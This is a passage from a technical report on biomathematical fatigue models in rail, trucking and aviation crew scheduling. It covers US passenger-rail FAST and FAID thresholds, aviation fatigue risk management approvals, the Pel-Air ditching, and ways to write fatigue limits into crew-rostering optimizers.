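| 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Score it; if it fails, reduce the fatigue or justify the schedule, and submit it to the agency |

Nobody has to score the assignment again if the evening train is a few minutes late. But if the delay keeps the crew at work past midnight, the railroad counts that day as night work when it calculates their days off.

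The exemption is lenient on early starts. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health told the agency that a 4 a.m. start can have the same effect as a night shift because the employee has to get up so early. With the 48-minute commute that Gertler and colleagues found among locomotive engineers, someone who starts at 4 a.m. has to leave home at 3:12 a.m. Railroads asked the agency to move the boundary to 3 a.m. The agency refused because 3 a.m. is the low point of the body clock, but it kept the 4 a.m. boundary even though people who start then have to wake at about that low point.

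### The threshold and the software version

A schedule violates the threshold if its FAST score is 70 or less, or its FAID score is 72 or more, for at least 20% of the time worked in a duty tour. A railroad has to use only one of the two models, and cost may influence its choice. The American Public Transportation Association told the agency that a FAST licence cost a railroad about $500,000 and a FAID licence about $25,000, though the agency disputed the FAST figure.

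Programmers can easily get the direction of the limit wrong because a tired crew has a low score in FAST and a high one in FAID. For this reason, the Federal Railroad Administration (2011) replaced "exceed" the threshold, the wording in its proposal, with "violate" in the final rule. Software should follow the wording of the regulation, because the agency's explanation of the final rule differs from it in places. One passage describes the limits as below 70 and above 72, so a score of exactly 70 would pass. Another counts the 20% over the whole schedule rather than a single duty tour, which would let a railroad average one bad night with several good days.

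As of July 2026, the regulation names only two approved releases: the version of FAST that Fatigue Science issued on July 15, 2009, and version 2 of FAID, from September 2007. A railroad must get the agency's approval before using any other version for its analysis. This prevents a supplier from changing a legal limit through a software update. But it also prevents a railroad from switching without approval to a later version that estimates sleep better, and research on sleep estimates has continued since 2009.

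A railroad that wants to use a new model must submit it with evidence that it is scientifically valid. The evidence must meet the agency's two validation conditions, and a model with no threshold of its own can use one from an approved model, as FAID did. The agency publishes a notice, invites public comment and then decides.

### Schedules that fail and run anyway

A railroad can still run a schedule that violates the threshold. It can apply measures from its fatigue mitigation plan, such as a nap during a break, until the score is acceptable. It can also set up separate pools of on-call workers for mornings and evenings, or stop calling people between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. It then sends the schedule and the measures to the agency for approval.

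A nap counts only if the crew has at least 90 minutes for it. That allows about 15 minutes to fall asleep, up to 45 minutes of sleep, and 15 to 30 minutes to recover from sleep inertia. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority asked the agency to set the minimum at 60 minutes and let railroads decide their own nap policies. The agency refused both requests. It acknowledged that if employees don't know about the nap or why it matters, "the risk will not actually be reduced", so it made training compulsory. A schedule scored with a nap passes whether or not the crew takes it, because the agency can check only the arrangements on paper.

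If no measure reduces the risk enough, the railroad can declare the schedule operationally necessary. It must explain why and submit the schedule with any measures it has applied. The agency then weighs the need for the schedule against the risk. Section 228.407 does not define necessity. Railroads complained about the cost of hiring, and the public transportation association predicted that additional staff would cost more than $15 million at five commuter railroads and $12 million at Amtrak, the national passenger operator. The agency replied that no railroad would have to hire, because they could use naps and other measures or submit a declaration.

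A railroad that changes a schedule needing approval must submit the new version before using it, but can run it while the agency decides. The railroad may not use a schedule the agency has disapproved. Planning software could therefore treat the fatigue threshold as a trigger for review rather than a hard constraint. The optimizer could propose a schedule that violates the threshold, as long as the software flagged it and someone at the railroad submitted it before use and withdrew it if the agency disapproved.

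The railroad must also consult its workers and their unions in good faith about the failing schedules, the measures and the submissions. If they can't agree, the workers can send the agency a statement, which the agency must consider. The agency audits schedules and measures every two years, and railroads must review their mitigation plans at least that often.

### How the FAID threshold became 72

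Tabak and Raslear had translated a FAST score of 70 into a FAID score of 63.18 and rounded it to 60, which the agency used in its proposed rule. Two railroad associations then sent in data showing that 10.6% of the schedules they had analyzed violated that limit, while the agency had expected 2.5%. Some of the violating schedules fell entirely between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m., the hours the agency planned to exempt as safe.

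The agency again used the line linking the two models, this time to calculate a 99% confidence interval for the average FAID score that corresponds to a FAST score of 70. The upper end was 72.16. The agency adopted a threshold of 72, under which only 2.11% of the associations' schedules failed.

The agency's reasoning has several weaknesses. It chose the upper end of the interval, which favored the railroads. An interval of this kind extends about equally far on both sides of the estimate, so the lower end would be about 54. The interval also describes uncertainty about an average, and individual schedules vary much more, so it doesn't support the agency's claim that a schedule over 72 had only a 1% chance of not posing the level of fatigue that the threshold represents. The expected 2.5% came from the survey of passenger crews, where it was a share of working time, not of schedules. Tabak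 and Raslear's study classed FAID scores of 70 to 80 as extreme fatigue, yet scores of 70 and 71 now pass.

The change may still have had little effect on safety. One of the two sets of averages behind the line gave a threshold of about 75 on its own, and in the accident study the risk hardly changed between FAST scores of 60 and 90. But a higher limit allows more tired people to work. By the estimate from Tabak and Raslear's figures, about a third of the hours that FAID scores between 60 and 70 would score below 70 in FAST, and all of those hours now pass.

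Railroads had asked for a threshold of 90. Their consultant had scored 101 schedules with both models and matched the scores where they clustered. The agency objected that the sample was not random and that an analysis without accident data could not show where risk begins. Both objections are sound, but the agency also moved its own threshold after seeing how many schedules failed.

The table converts the various FAID figures to FAST scores, using the agency's line.

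| FAID score | Where it comes from | Approximate FAST score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Proposed rule, March 2011 | 73 |
| 63 | Tabak and Raslear's calculation | 70 |
| 72 | Final rule, August 2011 | 63 |
| 80 | Subject of the New South Wales warning | 56 |
| 90 | Requested by the railroads | 48 |

The figure of 80 comes from a warning by ITSR, then the rail regulator in New South Wales, that a lower score does not show that a person is free of fatigue or that a schedule is appropriate. Some operators were presumably treating 80 as a pass mark. In a second alert, *Use of bio-mathematical models of human fatigue* (2011), ITSR noted that the American study of FAID supported its warning. It asked operators to review the study and consider how far it applied to their own work, but did not replace 80 with another number. An optimizer with any FAID limit makes the mistake ITSR warned about, because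 it treats every schedule within the limit as acceptable.

### What railroads and unions said about the models

Railroads argued that FAST and FAID were not precise enough to justify a specific threshold. They also said that the safe level of fatigue depended on the work, so crews sorting cars in a yard could be more tired than crews driving passenger trains. The agency replied that with a specific number, railroads would know exactly what they had to do to comply. It had not tested either model on passenger accidents because there were too few, so it relied on the similarity of the work on freight and passenger trains and on the laboratory basis of FAST.

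The railroads conceded that the threshold would cause few problems for passenger service. They worried that someone would later want to extend it to freight, where it might rule out acceptable schedules.

In the debate over days off, railroads and unions both used the models to score hypothetical schedules with more consecutive workdays than the agency planned to allow, and the schedules passed. The unions argued that the limit on daytime work was therefore subjective rather than scientific. The agency agreed that the scores did not support its particular limit but kept it. The models treat time off as available for sleep, but people who never have a day off eventually use some of that time for errands, meals and commuting. In the agency's surveys, passenger crews on split shifts averaged a 13.75-hour day, including the break and the commute, and slept 6.18 hours.

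A strong reason to keep hours rules alongside a fatigue threshold is that an optimizer with only the threshold could schedule people for weeks without a day off and still produce acceptable fatigue scores. Required days off don't depend on the model's assumptions about sleep, so they also protect people when those assumptions are wrong.

### Freight railroads can choose

The agency declined to extend compulsory modelling to freight. The largest freight railroads, passenger railroads and railroads with poor safety records must each have an approved fatigue risk management programme, but they can choose whether to use a model in it (Federal Register, 2022). Thomas Raslear, who had written the agency's validation procedure, and the Institutes for Behavior Resources, which supplies SAFTE-FAST, both told the agency that models were essential. The agency called models valuable but said that a railroad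 could manage fatigue effectively without one.

The agency gave several reasons. Congress had told railroads to design programmes around their own operations, so the agency didn't want to prescribe a particular method. Some railroads might have fatigue risks that work schedules don't reveal. Much railroad work has no schedule to score in advance, because crews wait for a call.

The last problem is less serious if a railroad uses the model when it calls a crew instead of when it draws up a roster. While the passenger rule was still a draft, a task force of railroad, union and agency representatives suggested linking crew-management software to the hours records and a fatigue model. Before a dispatcher assigned someone, the software would check that person's recent work and warn the dispatcher if the score violated the threshold. The worker would then have to confirm that they were fit to work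 and could refuse the assignment, because the model predicts only the average person's fatigue. Everyone in the working group liked the idea, but most of the railroads did not yet keep suitable electronic records.

Raslear also wanted the agency to define fatigue hazards more clearly. The agency refused because railroads might check only the listed hazards and ignore others in their own operations. ITSR's warning about a score of 80 reflects a similar worry that companies will stop looking for hazards once they meet the official standard.

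Some comments concerned precision scheduled railroading, a set of scheduling practices that railroads say optimize train movement. The agency said that these practices must include limits such as the hours laws but could still create fatigue hazards, and that railroads have to consider their scheduling practices when they write their plans. For freight, then, the legal hours are compulsory constraints, and each railroad decides with its workers and the agency what else to add.

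Railroads had to submit their plans by July 13, 2023, and have three years to implement them once the agency approves them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for an FRMP plan*, each plan must state its goals and describe how the railroad analyzes fatigue risk. Railroads must also assess their programmes every year. The agency can run a railroad's schedules through a model as part of its oversight, and it routinely uses tools such as FAID when it investigates accidents that may involve human error. It could therefore score a freight railroad's schedules even if the railroad does not use a model itself.

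Congress sets the fixed limits on freight crews, but railroads can apply for waivers. According to a Federal Railroad Administration notice, the association of short-line railroads asked in September 2025 to add six companies to an existing waiver from the rule on rest after consecutive working days.

The passenger rule does not cover subways and other city systems that are separate from the national rail network. The Federal Transit Administration, which oversees them, began considering rules on hours and fatigue in October 2023. PolicyRisk's *Transit Fatigue Rules Hit Pause Before They Ever Become Rules* reports that the agency withdrew the effort on July 1, 2025, and said that its existing requirement for general safety plans covered fatigue.

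### Trucks: a model to compare the rules

In 2005, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates US trucking, used a fatigue model to estimate how many crashes different hours rules would prevent. *Analysis of Changes in Crashes*, a chapter of its impact analysis, describes the method. The agency's analysts took typical truck drivers' schedules from industry surveys and ran them through a model developed at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. The model predicted reaction-time test results for every 15 minutes of driving. The analysts converted reaction times into crash risk using results from volunteers who drove a truck simulator after different amounts of sleep. They then scaled the risk to match the share of real crashes that fatigue appeared to cause.

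The analysts put fatigue's share of crashes at about 8%, adding 7.25% from a national database of fatal crashes to a fifth of the crashes attributed to inattention. The size of the predicted benefits depends heavily on this estimate. In another count in the same chapter, covering 53,249 trucks in fatal crashes from 1991 to 2002, fatigue was a factor in only 1.9% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first excludes crashes that were mainly the fault of other vehicles. But the difference shows how uncertain the size of the benefits was, even if the model ranked the schedules correctly.

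The Walter Reed model also left out time on task, the effect that mattered most for the rule. A federal appeals court had questioned the agency's decision to allow 11 hours of driving a day instead of 10. The model could account for lost sleep and time of day but not for the strain of the eleventh hour itself, so the analysts had to estimate that effect from crash records.

In the 1991–2002 data, 94 trucks were in fatal crashes during the eleventh hour of driving, and nine of the drivers were recorded as fatigued. That is 9.6%, about five times the overall share of 1.9%. With only nine cases, the true ratio could plausibly be from about three to nine. The ratio also measures how often fatigue was recorded in fatal crashes, not how often drivers crashed per hour of driving. Driving for an eleventh hour was illegal at the time, so the drivers who did it may have differed from those who would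 do it legally. Two smaller data sets gave ratios a little above three, but one included only 34 drivers who had reached the eleventh hour.

The agency kept fixed limits on driving and rest. Using a model to compare rules is easier than using one to approve schedules, because errors that affect every option equally largely cancel out in a comparison. The analysts also needed only averages over many drivers. Neither advantage applies when software uses the same model to decide whether one driver can take a particular load tonight.

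## Getting a model accepted by aviation regulators

Aviation regulators mostly do not require a fatigue model from an airline that follows the rules on working hours. An airline that wants to exceed a limit in those rules must show that its own arrangement is at least as safe, and it can use a fatigue score as part of its case. US passenger railroads, by contrast, must score many of their schedules with an approved fatigue model and compare the result with a fixed threshold.

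### At least as safe as the hours rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets civil aviation standards, requires member countries to have rules on crews' working hours. Countries may also let an airline depart from those rules under an approved fatigue risk management system, in which the airline collects data on crew fatigue and acts on the findings.

In the United States, Part 117 of the aviation regulations limits pilots' flying time and duty and sets their minimum rest. Under section 117.7 (eCFR, *Fatigue risk management system*), an airline may exceed a limit only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved a system that guards against accidents and incidents caused by fatigue at least as well as the rules do. The approval covers only the operations the airline names, which can be a single route.

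Fatal accidents are too rare to show that two schedules are equally safe, so the FAA compares fatigue instead. It compares the proposed schedule with a similar flight that complies with the rules, which it calls a "Safety Standard Operation" in slides from 2017. This suits fatigue models, which are better at ranking schedules than at measuring how tired people are. But any weakness in the rules carries over, because a new schedule can leave pilots exhausted and still pass if the legal flight exhausts them equally. The choice of comparison flight may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

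*Preparing Safety Cases for Operating Outside Prescriptive Fatigue Risk Management Regulations* (Gander, Mangie and colleagues, 2017) explains that ICAO lets regulators approve minor variations from the rules without a full fatigue risk management system, and that EASA does so but the FAA does not. A European airline must still present a safety case, a written argument that it can manage the risk. Several small variations can be hard to assess together, and the regulator decides when an airline has so many that it needs the full system. Night duties longer than 10 hours are legal under the European rules, but airlines must actively manage the fatigue risk. The guidance to the European rule, which Britain has kept as the UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.FTL.120 Fatigue risk management (FRM)*, refers airlines to ICAO's manual for the method.

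### The evidence an airline must bring

The FAA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems for Aviation Safety* (2013) describes the US process in five phases, divided into nine "gates" that an airline must pass in order. The guidance isn't binding, but it sets out a method that the agency will accept.

| Phase | The airline | The FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning (gates 1–4) | Names the limit it wants to exceed and explains why; supports the idea with model results or other data; sets up fatigue reporting; designs a study | Reviews the study design |
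| 2. Application (gates 5–6) | Submits its policies, training and study plan | Checks that they are in place and agrees the safety indicators |
| 3. Data collection plan (gate 7) | Gives details of the trial flights | Models the fatigue on those flights; grants a temporary exemption if the trial needs one |
| 4. Demonstration (gate 8) | Flies the schedule, measures the crews and analyses the results | Approves the system, or rejects it and recommends changes |
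| 5. Monitoring (gate 9) | Reports every quarter for two years, twice in the third year and then annually | Sets how long the approval lasts; audits at least quarterly for the first two years |

The study has to combine crews' ratings of their own fatigue, an objective performance test, sleep records, and some measure of the body clock. Before collecting data, the airline must write its statistical analysis plan, choose a statistic from each measurement (for a reaction-time test, perhaps the number of lapses), and decide what value counts as safe. That value has to come from flights under the existing rules. The airline also has to recruit volunteers without bias and measure them again on their next trip, which can reveal fatigue that one night's rest did not remove.

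A model helps most before the trial, when nobody has flown the schedule. After that, the FAA lets an airline use a model to supplement its measurements, for example by estimating performance from recorded sleep. The airline must justify its choice of model, list every assumption, parameter and starting condition, and use the model to score a baseline under the existing rules. Without these disclosures, an inspector could not tell whether a score depended on an assumed nap, as the scores of some Brazilian rosters did.

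During the schedule's first four months in service, the airline checks the model again by comparing its crews' results with the model's predictions and with the safety standards from the trial. By the fourth month, pilots should be reporting fatigue about as often per flight as they do under the ordinary rules.

### Approval without a fatigue score

Gander and colleagues, including Mangie, who worked at Delta Air Lines, describe a successful application in detail. Three pilots on a long flight take turns resting. Part 117 requires the pilot who will land the plane to have two consecutive hours available for rest in the second half of the duty. On duties of up to about 14 hours, this could force that pilot to take the last of the three breaks. The airline wanted to let the landing pilot choose the second or third break.

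Pilots said that the second break fell between meal services, when the cabin was quieter, and that the third break sometimes came when their body clocks made it hard to sleep. In the limited data from before the rule, landing pilots had chosen the third break on only 6% of flights.

The airline listed all 4,151 flights in April 2014 that the change could affect. It estimated how long the landing pilot would have been awake at the top of descent, where the plane starts down towards the airport.

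| | Awake at top of descent, second break | Awake at top of descent, third break |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest flight (7 h 2 min) | 2 h 30 min | 50 min |
| Longest flight (11 h 59 min) | 4 h 9 min | 50 min |

By this measure the second break is worse. The airline replied that Part 117 lets two pilots fly for up to nine hours without in-flight rest if their duty starts between 5 a.m. and 7.59 p.m., so the rule already allows pilots to fly after being awake for at least ten hours. This is a fair argument under an equivalence test, and it shows how a lenient rule makes the test easier to pass. The estimates also assume that the pilots slept until 20 minutes before the end of the break.

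The airline then compared the timing of the breaks with the pilots' body clocks. It set aside 1,537 flights that two pilots could legally have flown and 551 for which it could not tell which time zone the pilots' body clocks were on. It sorted the remaining 2,063 flights by departure and arrival time, using the time at the pilots' home base. On 142 flights that left before 2 a.m. and arrived after 8 a.m., the second break probably offered the better chance of sleep. On many others, neither break was clearly better.

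The FAA did not accept this reasoning alone and asked for a validation study. In 280 pilot reports, the third break was not consistently better for sleep, or for fatigue and sleepiness at the top of descent. The agency approved the change.

The airline used five kinds of evidence, none of which was a fatigue model's score. Gander and colleagues list models as one optional source, alongside published research and data from similar flights. Under the resulting rule, the landing pilot's break must be at least a third of the available rest time, and no less than 1 hour 45 minutes. Planning software can easily check this from the timetable without a model, although the rule is based on data about people's sleep.

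### China's pandemic round trips

A Chinese study relied much more on a model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, China's aviation regulator let airlines fly out and back without an overnight stay if at least three complete crews were on board, which reduced the pilots' risk of infection abroad. The maximum duty rose to as much as 35 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for a four-pilot crew under the normal rules.

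Sun, Sun and colleagues noted in *Flight crew fatigue risk assessment for international flights under the COVID-19 outbreak* (2022) that nobody had studied pilots' fatigue under this exemption. They used SAFE, the UK aviation model, to predict fatigue risk for schedules under both sets of rules, with departures at 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. Crews flying under the exemption mostly had a similar or lower predicted risk. Their risk was higher in a few periods, when both groups were either at low risk or resting.

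The researchers then tested two groups of 120 pilots on real flights, one under each policy. The pilots rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale and took a five-minute reaction-time test before, during and after their duties. Both groups' ratings stayed below 6, the study's limit for fatigue risk, and closely matched the model's predictions. Reaction speed changed by a similar amount or less on the exempted flights. Sun and colleagues concluded that the exemption had not increased fatigue overall.

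The result is plausible because twice as many pilots shared the work and nobody had to sleep in a distant time zone. But Gander and colleagues cite recordings of brain activity showing that sleep in an aircraft bunk is lighter and more broken than sleep on the ground, so pilots on a long duty with plenty of bunk time may be less rested than their roster suggests. The study also assumed that flights from Shanghai to Frankfurt and from Chongqing to Amsterdam were equally tiring.

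The main weakness is that the exemption allowed duties of up to 35 hours. Sun and colleagues report that researchers have validated SAFE for duties of up to 22 hours, and argue that it can be extrapolated to 30. A planner who makes a SAFE score a hard constraint should also cap duties at 22 hours, because the software still produces scores for duties longer than that.

China's regulator also changed the limits before the researchers checked whether the change was reasonable, whereas the FAA's process puts the evidence first. Changing the limits first may be unavoidable in an emergency, but it meant that crews were flying the schedules before anyone had measured their fatigue.

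### One tool among several

ICAO's main guidance for regulators is its *Manual for the Oversight of Fatigue Management Approaches* (Doc 9966, 2016, revised 2020). ICAO defines a fatigue model as a program that predicts crew fatigue and has limitations users need to understand, and calls it "an optional tool (not a requirement)". Australia's regulator, CASA, wrote in 2010 that a fatigue risk management system does not need a model.

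CASA's *Biomathematical Fatigue Models* (2014) gives fuller advice. IATA has put a condensed version online, which advises validating score limits locally. IATA repeats that advice almost word for word in its own 2025 guidance, so the agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than two independent reviews would be. The advice does fit the test results from railways and airlines.

IATA's white paper *Uses and Limitations of Biomathematical Fatigue Models* (2025) says that neither airlines nor regulators should let a model alone decide whether a flight goes ahead, which rules out the simplest way of using one in planning software. It also states that "an optimizer used in conjunction with a model does not constitute an FRMS" (fatigue risk management system). It cautions that models may detect the effects of short sleep better than those of workload and long duties.

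The longer annex to the white paper gives several reasons for this caution, the first being that fatigue and accident risk may not peak at the same time. According to IATA, sleepiness is greatest between about 3 and 5 a.m., but the risk of accidents and injuries, adjusted for the amount of work done at each hour, peaks at around midnight. Other evidence conflicts with this, including a transport study in Scott-Marshall's review that found a peak at 3 a.m. If IATA is right, an optimizer that moved work from 4 a.m. to midnight could improve its fatigue score while increasing the risk of accidents.

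Models also leave out the long-term effects of irregular hours. IATA cites a study in which cabin crew who had five days or less to recover between long trips across time zones did worse on cognitive tests than crew who had longer. IATA believes that such chronic effects account for most of the extra accident risk of abnormal schedules, which would mean that models "may grossly underestimate risk". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few studies, and shift workers can differ from day workers in other ways. But a model that covers only the past week or two could not show the effect even if it were large.

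Finally, no model defines an acceptable level of fatigue. IATA points out that a level of risk tolerable for a crop-spraying pilot may not be tolerable for the crew of a large airliner. Setting a limit on a fatigue score is partly a decision about how much risk to accept, and somebody has to take responsibility for it.

Regulators may need more help assessing fatigue risk than existing guidance offers. African Pilot's *ICAO pushes for stronger fatigue management in aviation* reports that an ICAO working paper called for a full review of Doc 9966, because many operators and regulators did not know how to quantify fatigue risk or interpret the data.

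### The ditching off Norfolk Island

An accident in 2009 showed how an operator can come to depend on a score. At about 8.35 p.m. Sydney time on 17 November, a manager at the Australian company Pel-Air assigned two pilots to collect a patient from Samoa. They took off at 11.42 p.m. and, according to their flight plans, were due in Samoa at about 6 a.m. Sydney time. They rested there during the day and left again at 4.45 p.m.

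When they reached Norfolk Island, a remote Australian territory where they planned to refuel, it was dark, the cloud was low, and they did not have enough fuel to fly to another airport. After four failed approaches, they ditched in the sea. All six people on board got out, two of them with serious injuries, and a search boat picked them up 85 minutes later.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its first report in 2012. After a Senate inquiry and a Canadian review criticised the investigation, the bureau reopened it and collected more evidence, including on how the company managed fatigue. The final report, *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching involving Israel Aircraft Industries Westwind* (ATSB, 2017), mostly concerns fuel planning and weather information. The accident should not be attributed to a fatigue model.

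The ATSB (2017) concluded that Pel-Air had put too much weight on scores from FAID, a model that scores schedules from hours of work, and lacked the expertise to understand the model's assumptions. The company also had too few other controls on the length and timing of duty, rest and standby.

The ATSB (2017) also found that the guidance for FAID did not mention one of the model's limitations. FAID counts only the past seven days' work, so pilots who have hardly worked that week get a low score however badly they have slept. Air ambulance crews can easily be in this position, because they may wait on standby for days and then fly through the night. InterDynamics, the company that supplies FAID, published a document in response to this finding in October 2017, eight years after the accident.

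According to Australian Aviation's *The Human Factor* (2018), the captain had slept only three to three and a half hours before the return flight. The duty times would not have shown this, because they left more than ten hours between the planned arrival and the next departure.

According to an Australian Senate committee report, CASA sent Pel-Air 34 requests for corrective action and one safety alert between June 2005 and the accident, and the main findings concerned the company's fatigue risk management system and its training and checking of crews. CASA knew that the system had faults, but Pel-Air was still flying under it. In December 2017, Australia's rail regulator passed the findings on to railways, which also use FAID (ONRSR, 2017).

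A planner can guard against this error by adding a second rule that does not depend on the FAID score. With only the FAID limit, the software would accept almost any single night duty after a quiet week. For crews coming off standby, the second rule could limit the time between waking, as reported by the crew, and the end of duty.

### What models add to hours rules

Hours rules also miss dangerous fatigue, as supporters of models point out. The FAA says traditional rules assume fatigue builds up steadily with time on the job and do not account for how lost sleep and the body clock interact. The NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes fixed limits as a single line of defence that treats everything inside the limits as safe.

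Part 117 still shows the problem. Two pilots may fly for up to nine hours whether their duty starts at 9 a.m. or 7 p.m. Suppose that both crews get up at 7 a.m., take off an hour after reporting and fly for nine hours, ignoring any change of time zone. The first crew lands at 7 p.m. and the second at 5 a.m. With the refitted three-process equations, the pilots' sleepiness at landing is:

| Reports for duty | Lands | Hours awake | Predicted KSS |
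|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | 7 p.m. | 12 | 4.1 |
| 7 p.m., no nap | 5 a.m. | 22 | 7.5 |
| 7 p.m., nap from 2 to 4 p.m. | 5 a.m. | 13 since the nap | 6.9 |

The limit on flying time is the same in all three cases, but the model's scores for them span more than three points on a nine-point scale. The FAA makes pilots responsible for napping before an evening duty, and the scores depend heavily on whether they do. The model is also useful because it can predict this difference before anyone flies the schedule.

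Developers of SAFE also argue that it can cover more than sleep, because they built it from airline data and included the number of flights and crew size. Sun and colleagues agree and say that models based only on sleep and the body clock will always underestimate crews' fatigue. But such models can also overestimate it, for instance when they leave out caffeine. The argument is still a good reason to prefer a model that suits the type of work being scheduled.

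Models can also support stricter rules. Rodrigues and colleagues based safety recommendations on their earlier SAFTE-FAST study of Brazilian rosters, and Brazil's national committee for preventing air accidents endorsed the recommendations in November 2022. Because the model supported extra protection, an error in its scores would probably have reduced airlines' flexibility. When an airline uses a model to exceed a limit, a similar error could put tired pilots in the cockpit, so regulators are right to ask for more evidence.

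The FAA's 2013 guidance allows airlines to build a model's findings into their planning software as rules that avoid conditions the model associates with too much fatigue. An airline can therefore use the model as a hard constraint within the legal limits without asking for an exemption. For schedules outside those limits, the software must also enforce the conditions the FAA attached to its approval, even when the model gives a schedule a good score.

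Airlines usually build trips first and then combine them into monthly rosters. IATA warns that a model may rate the risk differently when scoring a single trip than when scoring the whole roster. A trip that passes on its own can fail after three short nights, so the software has to score the whole roster once the trips are joined.

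## Writing the limit into the optimizer

Airlines build trips first and monthly rosters second because the whole problem is too large to solve at once. *Combining Benders decomposition and column generation for integrated crew pairing* (2017) defines a trip, or pairing, as a sequence of flights, connections and rests that starts and ends at the same crew base. The first step finds the cheapest set of legal pairings that covers every flight exactly once. Ward and depot rosters can take the same mathematical form.

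### Choosing among candidates

The optimizer works from a list of candidates, each a sequence of work that one person or crew could do. Candidate j has a cost c_j, which includes wages, hotels and travel. A variable x_j equals 1 if the plan uses the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then to

minimize Σ c_j x_j

so that, for every flight i, Σ x_j = 1 over the candidates that contain flight i.

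The condition means that exactly one crew covers each flight. The measure can be something other than money. In *Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning* (2025), the optimizer assigns each pairing to exactly one pilot and maximizes the pilots' satisfaction with their schedules.

A large airline has far too many possible pairings to list. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark for programs written by language models, names the usual remedy, column generation, and says that commercial solvers handle monthly schedules with tens of thousands of flights. The solver starts with a modest list of candidates and solves an easier version of the problem in which x_j can be a fraction. The solution gives a price π_i for each flight, roughly what the plan currently pays to cover it. A second program then searches for a new sequence that costs less than the prices of its flights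 added together:

c_j − Σ π_i < 0

Adding such a sequence to the list can make the plan cheaper, and the two programs alternate until none remain. Planners can enforce a fatigue limit in the program that builds sequences or in the final choice among them.

### Why hours are easy and fatigue is hard

Hours rules can be long, but they add up. Goel and Vidal (2012), in *Hours of Service Regulations in Road Freight Transport*, set out the truck rules of four jurisdictions. The standard Australian rules alone have five overlapping windows, from 5¼ hours of work in any 5½ to 72 hours in any seven days. Each is a sum with a ceiling, such as

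h₁ + h₂ + … + h_k ≤ 72

where the h's are the hours of work in the window. A program that builds a sequence keeps a few running totals, adds each new piece of work to them, and resets some of them after a long enough rest.

Fatigue scores can't be added up in this way, because the same shift can produce different scores. The worker in the night-shift example reached a KSS of 7.5 without a nap, 6.9 with one and 7.7 on her second night, although her hours were the same each time. The software therefore can't store a fixed fatigue score for each shift, as it does for cost, and add up the scores.

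The equations cause less trouble than they seem to. If the software divides time into half-hour steps, the sleep term S of the three-process model changes by a simple rule while a person is awake:

S_next = 2.4 + 0.9825 × (S_now − 2.4)

When sleep and wake times are fixed, the fatigue calculation is linear, and the body-clock terms depend only on the time of day. But if the solver chooses both how rested someone is at the start and how long they stay awake, it has to multiply one unknown by a function of another, which an ordinary mixed-integer solver can't do directly. A designer can avoid this by calculating fatigue where the sequence of work is already known.

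### Five formulations

The simplest formulation discards bad candidates before the choice. The software scores every sequence and sets

x_j = 0 if the highest KSS in sequence j is above 7

The optimizer receives only the duty sequences that pass the fatigue check. This works with any fatigue model, including a supplier's program whose equations are secret, and an inspector can check the result by rescoring the roster. But the score is only as accurate as the assumption about how rested the person is at the start. Software that scores each duty as though the person began it fully rested will approve a fifth consecutive night shift if it would approve the first.

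A more demanding method carries the fatigue state along while the sequence is being built. The program stores S beside the running totals of hours and updates it with every duty and rest:

S_next = g(S_now, duty, rest)

When the score passes the limit, the program stops extending that sequence. It can also drop a partial sequence if another one ends at the same place and time, costs no more, has used no more of any hours limit, and leaves S at least as high. This comparison is safe with fixed sleep times, because a person with a higher S now never has a lower S later. SAFTE also adjusts the capacity of its sleep reservoir over long periods of short sleep, so the program has to compare at least two numbers, can drop fewer sequences, and takes longer to search.

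If the solver itself chooses start times or the length of rests, a programmer can replace the curve with straight pieces:

S ≈ a_m − b_m × t, for t in piece m

Here t is hours awake, and a whole-number variable picks the piece. For someone who wakes with S at 14, the true value after 21 hours is 7.93. A line joining the curve's values at 16 and 24 hours gives 7.98. This error is small but unsafe, because the line lies above the curve between those points and makes people look more alert than they are. A line that touches the curve at 20 hours gives 7.92 and can only overestimate fatigue, so it suits a hard limit better.

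Fatigue can also be a soft cost. If f_j is the number of hours that sequence j spends beyond the limit and λ is a price per hour, the optimizer solves

minimize Σ (c_j + λ f_j) x_j

Jeppesen's *Fatigue Risk Management Strategies Every Airline Should Implement*, advice from a supplier of crew-planning software, recommends this approach for pairings.

Finally, the optimizer can put safety first and cost second. It finds F*, the smallest total of fatigue that any plan can reach, and then solves

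minimize Σ c_j x_j, with Σ f_j x_j ≤ F* + δ

If δ is zero, the optimizer will accept any loss on its other objectives for the smallest reduction in fatigue, so a planner needs to choose a tolerance above zero. When no plan meets the threshold, the method still returns the least tiring plan available.

### The US rail rule as a constraint

In the text on eCFR, a schedule violates the US passenger-rail threshold if its FAST score is 70 or less for 20% or more of the time worked in a duty tour. To encode this, divide the duty into n half-hour intervals. Let E_t be the FAST score in interval t, to two decimal places, and let y_t be 1 if the interval counts as bad and 0 if not:

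E_t ≥ 70.01 × (1 − y_t)

Σ y_t < 0.2 × n

If the score is 70 or less, the first line holds only when y_t is 1, so the solver has to count that interval as bad. An eight-hour duty has 16 intervals, and 20% of 16 is 3.2, so the duty can include three bad intervals (90 minutes, or 18.75%) but not four (two hours, or 25%).

| Duty | Intervals | 20% of them | Most bad intervals allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
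| 6 hours | 12 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 10 hours | 20 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 12 hours | 24 | 4.8 | 4 |

In the 10-hour row, four bad intervals are exactly 20%, which is a violation. A constraint written as "at most 20%" would allow one bad interval too many.

The half-hour grid can also let a bad duty through. If the software reads the score only at the start of each interval, and the score drops to 70 just after a reading, nearly half an hour goes uncounted, so three counted intervals could represent almost two hours. Marking an interval as bad when the score is 70 or less at either end fixes this for a score that is steadily falling or rising.

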